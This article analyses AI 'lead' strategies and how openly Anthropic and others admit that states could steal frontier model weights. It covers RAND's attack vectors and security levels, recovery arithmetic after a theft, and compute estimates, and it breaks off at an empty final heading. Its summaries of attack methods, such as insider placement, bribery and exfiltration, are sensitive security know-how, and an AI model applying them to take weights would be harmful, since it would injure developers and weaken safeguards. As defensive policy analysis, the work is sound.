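# How openly AI lead strategies admit that the models could be stolen by states

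## Lead strategies, model weights and the levels of protection against theft

A lead strategy is a plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whose success depends on one country, coalition or company having more capable AI than its rivals for some period. AI companies, governments and independent writers have published such plans, and the rivals in them are mostly states. The plans differ over who should lead and what the leader should do with the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a lead of 12 to 24 months.

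A rival state can catch up by building better models of its own or by stealing the leader's. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A plan that depends on a lead therefore depends on keeping that file secure, whether or not the plan mentions it. The security gap is the difference between the protection a developer has and the protection it would need to keep out the states it hopes to outpace.

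### What the thief takes

Model weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training until a model gives good answers. A language model turns text into numbers and calculates the next piece of text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are factors. A finished model is little more than its weights and a much shorter description of how they fit together, called the architecture.

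*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, singled out the weights because a developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power ends up in them. A thief who has the weights avoids all of that spending. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gave an estimate of less than half a cent for the computing needed to run a model over a thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are more than two years old, but the argument depends on the ratio between them.

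A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and said a thief might infer it from the weights. Once the thief has the chips and the architecture, they can use the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions, which stay on the developer's servers, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

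Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. In some respects weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but the weights run to terabytes, so a large transfer may be noticed. Most employees who use a model also never need to read the whole file. But developers sell access to their models over the internet, which limits how far they can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

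### Other ways to lose a lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its ability without taking its weights. RAND's 2024 report lists it as a method of attack, but this report treats it separately from theft of the weights, because an author can warn of distillation without admitting that anyone could steal them.

Chip smuggling gives a rival the hardware to train or run models, but not the models themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as an export control issue, with inspectors who would check that nobody has diverted advanced chips.

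Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that training methods and design know-how are held in code, documents and people's memories, and that a conversation can be enough to pass them on. A stolen idea can improve many future models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

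### RAND's methods of attack and kinds of attacker

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six information-security specialists working for governments on national security. With their help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups.

Much of the list is ordinary computer crime. Attackers steal passwords, exploit outdated software, or find a forgotten copy of the file on a less guarded machine. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Other entries are espionage methods. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, tamper with a supplier's equipment, or pick up the signals a running computer leaks. The group for physical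 attacks ranges up to armed break-in and military takeover. Nevo and colleagues warn that in most cases, weakness against a single method is enough to compromise a developer, and RAND adds that strength against one group of methods does not make up for a gap in another.

The experts then rated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. Placing a candidate in a job at the company scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates, 3 for a leading intelligence service's standard operations and 5 for its top-priority operations. Bribery scored 4 for crime syndicates.

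In its summary, RAND counts about a dozen methods that only states are likely to manage, but in its chapter on attack vectors it counts eight. On either count, a company that has shut out criminals still needs more defenses to shut out a state. RAND also thought its ratings might be too low for the strongest attackers, since most of their operations never become public. Several of the national security experts told RAND so.

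RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales in 2026.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
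| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but good access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
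| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's definitions become more cautious at the top of the scale. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most operations of the corresponding class, but defines an SL5 system only as one for which someone could plausibly claim this.

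The last two rows both cover attacks by states, which affects how to read companies' claims about their security. SL4 covers a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, the kind that RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 times a year. Only SL5 covers operations against the few targets a government wants most. A company at SL4 could truthfully say that it defends its models against state attackers and still be vulnerable to a rival government's highest-priority operation.

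RAND leaves others to judge where a leading AI model would stand on that list. An author who argues that the most capable model will decide the balance of power between states has reason to expect the rival government to think so too, and therefore has reason to measure the developer's security against SL5. But the rival may see things differently, or have more pressing uses for its best people, in which case SL4 would cover much of the danger. A billion dollars is several times the training costs that RAND quoted. A state willing to spend that much on a theft would want to save time, or to get a model it could not build at any price because it lacked the chips or the skills. The theft would probably cost less, because RAND notes that intelligence services reuse their tools and infrastructure.

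### Whether a company could reach SL5

The measures quickly become more demanding from SL3 upwards. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, a developer isolates the machines that store the weights and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave them, so that copying a file of several terabytes would take a long time. Some of the experts thought this limit extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

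At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the developer needs them to serve users. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works with the system alone, and the protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to repair the system when it breaks down.

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", particularly for systems connected to the internet. It did not believe a developer could defend such systems against a determined and capable state by buying existing products and following normal industry practice. RAND also wanted sealed hardware modules that would run a model and allow limited further training without ever releasing the model's weights, but it knew of no one who had built them. It thought the necessary measures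 might take about five years, and doubted that anyone would develop them unprompted.

RAND also expected that a company would need help from what it calls the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. In its detailed benchmark, government agencies would advise on tamper-proof enclosures and the rules for secure facilities, and would draw up a short list of hardware suppliers that a developer could trust. They might also have to provide some of the software. The 2025 paper on an IAEA for AI likewise expects companies to turn to their own state's intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, says that government involvement may prove necessary.

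The experts RAND consulted agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's 2024 conclusion therefore combines divided opinions, and nobody had tested it by building an SL5 system and attacking it.

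RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about one part of the problem. It argues that operators could already use proven technologies to build well-protected centres for running finished models. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A company serving the general public could hardly run its whole business under those restrictions, and it would still have to protect the weights while training the next model.

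### Five questions for every plan

The five questions below are for comparing how candid different planners are, and the same five apply to each text. They were written for this reference, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. Existing assessments have other purposes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades the policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, on points such as whether each risk threshold has a matching numerical threshold for containment.

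1. Do the authors name theft of weights? General remarks about cybersecurity or intellectual property do not count, and neither do warnings about distillation or smuggled chips.
2. Do they name states as the thieves? If they do, the difference between SL4 and SL5 makes it worth asking which state operations they mean.
3. Do they say how good protection is now? A security level would answer this, and so would a plain statement of which attackers the company can and cannot stop.
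4. Do they say whether the company can reach the needed level alone? For SL5, RAND's answer in 2024 was that it probably could not.
5. Do they say what becomes of the plan if a rival steals the weights? The lead might shrink or disappear, and the leader might have to change course.

We read a text in full before concluding that it leaves out a subject, because an extract can only show what the text includes.

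A company can answer the third question by naming its level of protection on a scale such as RAND's, and doing so gives an attacker little to work with. RAND devised its scale partly so that companies and policymakers could discuss protection in shared terms. The company need not publish a detailed account of its security system, which would help attackers, and RAND accepts that developers know things about their defences that they cannot responsibly publish. Each document gets its own answers, because an organisation may discuss state theft at length in a security standard and leave it out of its strategy essay.

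## How much of a lead one theft would remove

Strategists who want to keep an AI lead might have a good reason to say little about theft. If computing power decides who leads, a rival that copies the best model but has far fewer chips gains only a temporary advantage, and the plan survives. This argument depends on how much of the lead a theft removes and how quickly the leader can win it back.

### A simple calculation

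Suppose a leader is 18 months ahead of a rival, the middle of the range in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's paper on competition with China. The rival steals the leader's newest model and needs d months to bring it into use. The leader keeps working during those months, so the gap on the day of first use is d. After that:

gap = d + (1 − r) × s

The variable s is the number of months since first use, and r is the rival's own pace of progress relative to the leader's. At r = 0.5, the rival makes half as much progress as the leader each month, so it falls another half month behind. The numbers are only illustrative.

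With d = 2 and r = 0.5, the lead drops from 18 months to 2. The leader regains the missing 16 months at half a month per month, which takes 32 months. Without the theft, it would have been 35 months ahead by then instead of 18, so the theft permanently removes 17 months of lead.

| Rival's pace (r) | Months of use until the lead is 12 months again | Months of use until it is 18 months again | Largest lead if the rival steals the newest model every year |
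|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 20 | 32 | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 40 | 64 | 5 months |
| 1 | never | never | 2 months |

The top row describes a rival that can run the stolen model but cannot improve on it. A rival could be in this position for a time, because the weights do not come with the training methods that produced them. Even then, the leader needs 16 months to recover. At r = 1, the lead stays at two months indefinitely.

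Repeated thefts do more damage, because each new copy resets the gap to d. With r = 0.5 and a theft every year, the lead grows from two months to eight between thefts and averages five. It would reach 12 months only if thefts were at least 20 months apart. A rival that kept its access to the developer's systems could copy new models without breaking in again.

The length of d depends on what the rival wants the model for. Anthropic argues that a regime controlling a model with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Jeff Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, objecting that Anthropic's evidence comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine. In his own research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, he found that they took far longer to spread, and that electrification changed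 armed forces over decades.

Ding's argument would lengthen d for a government that wanted to re-equip its army. It matters less for a government that gave the stolen model to its own AI researchers, who already run similar models. The argument also applies to the leader. If armies and economies take decades to absorb AI, an 18-month lead is worth less even before a theft.

### Why fewer chips would hold a thief back

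RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that similar models do not give two countries similar power. It compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the computing power, or compute, available to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put proportionally more of them to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. A thief running the same model on a tenth of the compute would get about a tenth of the work done.

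Chips also affect r. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which Anthropic points out also need compute. It expects a compute advantage to become an algorithmic one and then a lasting lead in AI. A thief short of chips would therefore be slow to train successors to the stolen model, and the leader's recovery would be closer to the upper rows of the table.

Anthropic says the United States would have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector if Washington tightens Chinese access to American compute. It attributes this figure to "one study", which it does not name in the text, so the figure is hard to check against its source. Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things.

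*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the current ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, without any tightening. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* implies a smaller advantage. It estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It takes its world total of 20 million from the research organisation Epoch AI. On those numbers, the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China.

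However, Chinese companies use slightly more than 1 million of China's 2.8 million chips remotely, mostly in data centres in Southeast Asia. Taking those away would raise the ratio to about 10 to 1. That is close to Anthropic's figure and depends on a similar condition, but Anthropic may have reached its figure another way. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15 percent of the world's compute and that countries other than China and the United States have 10 percent, which leaves the United States with five times China's share. It predicts little change through 2027.

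Estimates based on new production show a much larger gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Anthropic quotes the same percentages. These figures compare two companies' yearly output, but a state that stole a model could use every chip the country already owned, rented or had smuggled in.

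A change in American export policy could quickly shrink the US lead in compute. For compute produced in 2026, the think tank IFP estimates a US advantage of 21 to 49 times if no chips are exported to China or smuggled there. Unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the rules released in January could allow sales of up to 2 million chips. That would add about 70 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, though the orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count. An author who relies on compute to make up for weak security therefore also relies on export controls, which a government can relax.

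Comparing national totals of chips can also make a thief look weaker than it would be. A government could give one laboratory a large share of its country's chips, while American companies split theirs and need some of them to serve customers. If a thief had a tenth of the leader's chips but used half of them for research, and the leader used a fifth of its own, the leader's advantage in research would be 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

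Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The smuggled chips may be scattered, and ChinaTalk questions how well they would work in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. This could become a bigger obstacle as training runs grow. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030.

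The compute argument is strongest where models must do a large amount of work, as in running an economy, and weaker where a few copies are enough, as in finding a flaw in a power grid's software. Anthropic treats the race for the most capable models as more important than the race to adopt them or sell them abroad, so the argument is less useful to Anthropic than to RAND, which thinks parity between models is the wrong concern.

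### A stolen model that does AI research

The calculation so far assumes that the theft leaves r unchanged. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, gives a reason to doubt that. Developers build some internal models to automate AI research or produce training data, and a thief could use these to create its own next generation of models. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for recommending stronger security for models that can automate research.

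If the stolen model raised r from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader would need 80 months to regain its 18-month lead instead of 32. At r = 1.1, the rival would catch up after 20 months and then pull ahead. This seems unlikely while the leader has the same model and many more chips, but the theft could do great damage even if r stayed well below 1.

Anthropic accepts that a rival can use American models to catch up. In the less favourable of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese laboratories approach parity partly because they still have access to American frontier models for research and development. With stolen weights, they could run those models on their own machines, and the developer could not cut off their access.

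The disagreement is about what limits the rival's progress. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Anthropic says that China's laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute. If so, automated researchers would mostly add talent, which those laboratories already have, and r would rise only slightly.

But talented researchers can still be scarce, and extra ones might find ways to get more out of each chip. The Cipher Brief article also predicts that a thief would use distillation to transfer the stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models, which would let limited hardware do more. Neither Anthropic nor the article estimates how much a stolen model would speed up the rival's research. It seems safer to assume that r would rise than that it would stay the same, because the leader expects the same model to speed up its own work.

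### Released and unreleased models

A theft cannot remove more of a lead than exists, and the lead measured today is much shorter than 18 months. Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists four recent results:

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
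| May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The two most recent results cover narrow skills, so they do not show that the general lag has grown since May. The estimate of the general lag is also uncertain. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

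*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's May figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. By the analysis's own account, its data are imperfect, and the way some testers access Chinese models may exaggerate the gap.

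The gap between open and closed models is also only an approximate measure of the gap between China and the United States. The top open-weight model in Epoch's October result, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is Chinese, but Chinese companies keep other models closed and may have better ones in development. Anthropic says only that American systems are "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a hearing the American lead was about seven months.

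If the lag is four to eight months and d = 2, a rival that stole a newly released model would save two to six months. It might get part of that benefit without theft by paying for access to the model and training its own model on the answers.

Stealing an unreleased model would remove more of the lead than stealing a released one. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader's best released model, and the leader is using another model internally that is four months further ahead. The real gap is then ten months. If the rival needs two months to put a stolen model to use, stealing the released model would cut the gap to six months, because that model is already four months behind the internal one. Stealing the internal model would cut the gap to two months. Outsiders could not distil the internal model, because they have no access to its answers. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story,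 China steals an American company's model before its release.

Epoch's figures also provide a check on r. If the general lag grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, the followers were moving at about 0.86 of the leaders' pace. At that ratio, a leader would need more than nine years to regain an 18-month lead after a theft. The two lags are averages over different periods, so 0.86 is only a rough estimate, but it is well above the 0.5 used earlier.

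Anthropic attributes the rivals' pace to smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation, and expects them to fall further behind if Washington acts against all three. A value of 0.5 therefore assumes that those policies work. They would also make a theft more valuable. Stealing the newest model saves a rival two months if it is four months behind, but 16 months if it is 18 months behind.

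## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic wants democracies to develop the most capable AI before authoritarian governments do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has made this case in essays and interviews since 2024, and the company has presented it to the White House and the Senate. Amodei expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he compared this to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel laureate in any field. Whoever controlled such AI could use it for science, intelligence analysis or swarms of drones.

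In the same interview, Amodei said that it would be very hard to stop states from stealing the best models, and that Anthropic would need the government's help. Anthropic's most detailed paper on competition with China, published in May 2026, does not mention stolen weights.

### The entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about the good that AI could do. In it, he also wanted democracies to form an "entente", an alliance that would get ahead in AI and use its advantage to set the terms for everyone else.

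The magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic". The physicist Max Tegmark, who attributes the term "entente" to both RAND and Amodei, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would work against American national security, whatever one's politics. Both critics reject the strategy, but theft is a problem even for people who accept it, because the alliance would have to keep control of the models it built.

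Amodei told ChinaTalk that when he wrote about locking down the supply chain in his 2024 essay, he meant the security of AI laboratories as well as export controls and chipmaking equipment. By his account, protection against theft was part of the entente from the start. But he gave this explanation afterwards, and most readers would think of chips when they saw "supply chain" by itself.

### What a two-year lead is for

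Amodei wants a lead partly for safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level, both would have good reason to keep pushing ahead. American opponents of safety laws could also say that slowing down would let China win, and he thinks they would be right. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its models safe and still be in front. He did not think a lead of more than two years was feasible.

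A theft could leave the leader without those six months to spare. If the leader is 24 months ahead and stops improving its models for six months to work on safety, a rival moving at half the leader's usual pace gains three months, cutting the lead to 21. But if the rival has stolen the newest model and brought it into use two months later, the lead before the pause is only two months, and the rival is a month ahead by the end. A developer that had not noticed the theft might pause for six months anyway.

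Amodei prefers to get the lead through export controls. After the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model in early 2025, he wrote in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He saw controls as a way to gain time without speeding up American development, since faster development would leave less time for care. Better security would also gain time by holding a rival back, although strict security can slow the developer's own work.

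Export controls can work even if some chips get through, because a rival that gets a twentieth of the chips it wants has only a twentieth of the computing power. Amodei thought that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, some of them probably smuggled, and he told ChinaTalk that nobody had designed the controls to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, because that many would cost tens of billions of dollars. Security for model weights has to prevent every theft, because a rival that copies the weights once has the whole model.

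### What Amodei said about state thieves

Jordan Schneider, interviewing Amodei for ChinaTalk, recalled that Amodei had said on another podcast about a year and a half earlier that a state would succeed in stealing model weights if this were its top priority. Schneider asked what would happen to the lead once Beijing decided that AI was the most important thing on the planet.

Amodei did not withdraw the earlier remark. He said preventing states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible. It would take help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which he expected to become good at defending computer systems. His answer implies that a country that wants to stay two years ahead has to keep its best models secret for about that long.

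Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by how dangerous they are, and each level has its own security requirements. Amodei said the company was then at ASL-2, whose security he described as strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. He said ASL-3 would stop strong attackers who did not work for a state, and only ASL-4 and ASL-5 would stop states. He added that the company had thought a lot about competition between the United States and China when it drew up these levels.

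Schneider was sceptical about relying on the government. He pointed out that it had failed to keep the commerce secretary's emails safe and that China could listen in on American phone calls. But he went straight on to ask how much know-how a thief would need, so Amodei never answered the objection. It is a fair one, although an agency can be bad at protecting its own email and still know a good deal about Chinese intelligence operations.

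Amodei thought that running a stolen model would be "not that difficult", but that using it to develop the next model would be much harder, because the developer would have optimised it for a different set of computers. But even if the thief made no further progress, a leader whose lead had fallen from 24 months to two would need 22 months to restore it. Amodei expected the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so the recovery could take up much of that period.

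### The submission to the White House

In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei summarised six proposals that Anthropic had recently sent to the White House for its AI Action Plan. Three concerned security. The first was export controls, which he called the most important policy for American national security in any field. The other two were government testing of models for dangers such as biological weapons, and more government help against industrial espionage.

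He told the audience that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that some of the secrets at stake were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and added that "they may be succeeding".

That is a frank admission, but it is about research ideas rather than model weights. Elsewhere in the talk, Amodei said that ASL-3 would bring security measures to prevent model theft, but he did not say there who the thieves might be.

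He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that the hosts of an American data centre in a country with divided loyalties might side with China and "abscond with a datacenter". This was one of his reasons for wanting to build data centres in the United States or allied countries. If that happened, China would get the chips and perhaps the weights of any models running on them.

### Chips first

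On 2 December 2025, Anthropic gave the Senate a narrower account. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), presented *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* to a subcommittee on East Asia and cybersecurity. He said the one point he wanted it to remember was that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could allow China to close the gap.

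Chhabra recommended that the United States keep advanced chips from China, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using American chips and models remotely, and agree with its allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. None of these recommendations addresses laboratory security. He did complain that Chinese companies were taking trade secrets from American laboratories, but he was referring to distillation.

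Chhabra's testimony contains good evidence that AI laboratories need protection. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including major technology companies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. Chhabra called the episode a harbinger and concluded that the United States and its allies needed the best AI for cyberdefence. AI developers are an obvious target for such hackers, but he did not discuss the risk that their model weights could be stolen.

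Chhabra had strong figures on chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made chips, and American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many. It was less certain whether Anthropic's allies in government could control China's access to chips. Chhabra urged the administration not to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, but President Trump announced that same month that Nvidia could sell them there.

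In January 2026 Amodei turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical period. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

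### The paper of May 2026

*2028*, which Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, is about how to gain and keep the lead in AI. The company thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It wants the advantage because the countries that build the best systems first will shape the rules for using them. It also expects a close race to discourage safety work, and thinks talks with China about safety would go better from a position of strength.

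According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling American chips or renting them in other countries. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. This is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. A footnote in the paper discusses a bill to extend the law to remote use, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but the Senate has not passed.

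Chinese laboratories also exploit American models by distilling them through thousands of fraudulent accounts and using them as research tools. Anthropic sees a "potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure the lead if Washington and its allies close both channels. *2028* does not mention a third possible channel, the theft of model weights.

The company then imagines two versions of 2028. In the favourable version, governments have closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. All the frontier laboratories are in the United States, and when they release a model with major new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable version, governments have not acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

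The wait until 2029 or 2030 depends on nobody stealing the American model. A thief who copied the weights shortly before release could start using the model at about the same time as the developer's first customers. The favourable version would also concentrate every model worth stealing in a few companies in one country.

The three policy requests follow from this account:

- Governments should close the loopholes in controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
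- They should restrict access to American models and deter distillation. Congress could make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government could help laboratories share intelligence about them.
- They should promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

In *2028*, Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage". A year earlier, Amodei used "industrial espionage" to mean the theft of secrets from inside American companies, when he asked for government help against it. The paper's evidence and remedies all concern customers misusing an account, although the phrase might lead readers to think it also covers break-ins and bribed employees.

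The omission is harder to understand because Anthropic describes the likely thief in some detail. It writes that the Chinese Communist Party hacks major corporations and government agencies. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, military hackers use AI to break into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, but Anthropic does not suggest that they might also break into an AI laboratory.

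In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had developed such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate more American infrastructure. Stealing Mythos before its release would have given China much the same ability, though not exclusive use of it.

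Anthropic comes closest to the subject in one sentence of the favourable version, where it expects American security experts to use advanced AI to make "our national security assets, IP, and communications networks more secure". Here better security is a benefit of having the lead, but the leader would also need good security before 2028 to gain that lead. Present models might already help. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic could presumably use its models on its own systems too, but *2028* does not claim this, and attackers with capable models would also benefit.

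In ChinAI, Jeff Ding accuses the company of an "unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence" and compares its papers on China to religious dogma. The comparison seems harsh, since *2028* calls its own estimates of the American lead "necessarily uncertain". But the paper presents the lead as something that good policy on chips and distillation could secure, and it doesn't discuss whether a single theft could undo it.

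### Security as a matter of regulation

Theft reappeared a month later in Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI roughly as it regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Developers would have to adopt "strong security standards that protect their model weights" and regularly hire or assign people to test their systems by attacking them. They should also work with the government to defend themselves against "major threat actors".

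That phrase probably includes foreign intelligence services, since a company would need less government help against ordinary criminals. But Amodei does not name any state in this passage. He also does not say how strong the standards should be or how well Anthropic would meet them.

In a later section of the same essay, on keeping democracies in the lead, Amodei argues that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants a coalition of democracies that shares AI's benefits among its members and denies outsiders the means of building it, which would give them a strong reason to join. The idea is close to the entente of 2024, with more detail about what members would do for one another.

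Amodei lists chips and chipmaking equipment in the coalition's supply chain. Laboratory security is not on the list, although he had told ChinaTalk that it was part of what he meant by the supply chain in 2024. Members would defend one another with AI, including AI-led cyberdefences, which could cover laboratories, but he does not say so. Laboratory security matters to such a coalition because a government that had stolen a leading model would have less reason to accept the coalition's conditions, and members that ran frontier models in their own data centres would create more places to steal them from.

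In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei denied ever asking for such a ban. He named three measures he did support: keeping chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models. Preventing theft from laboratories is not among them, though the statement does quote Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces.

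Amodei's main fear in the statement is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's. He argues that China cannot do this without American chips, and that distillation can at best bring it to within a few months of the frontier. That limit does not apply to theft, since a stolen copy of the weights would be as capable as the original.

Put to four of these texts, the five questions get very different answers:

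| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk interview, early 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes: fairly ordinary for a technology company | Yes: it needs the US government | In part: the thief could run the model but would struggle to build the next one |
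| Chhabra's testimony, December 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Amodei, June 2026 | Yes | Only as "major threat actors" | No | In part: it should work with the government | No |

The fullest answers came after an interviewer asked about theft. The two texts that give no answer deal most directly with competition with China.

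### Why Anthropic may have left theft out

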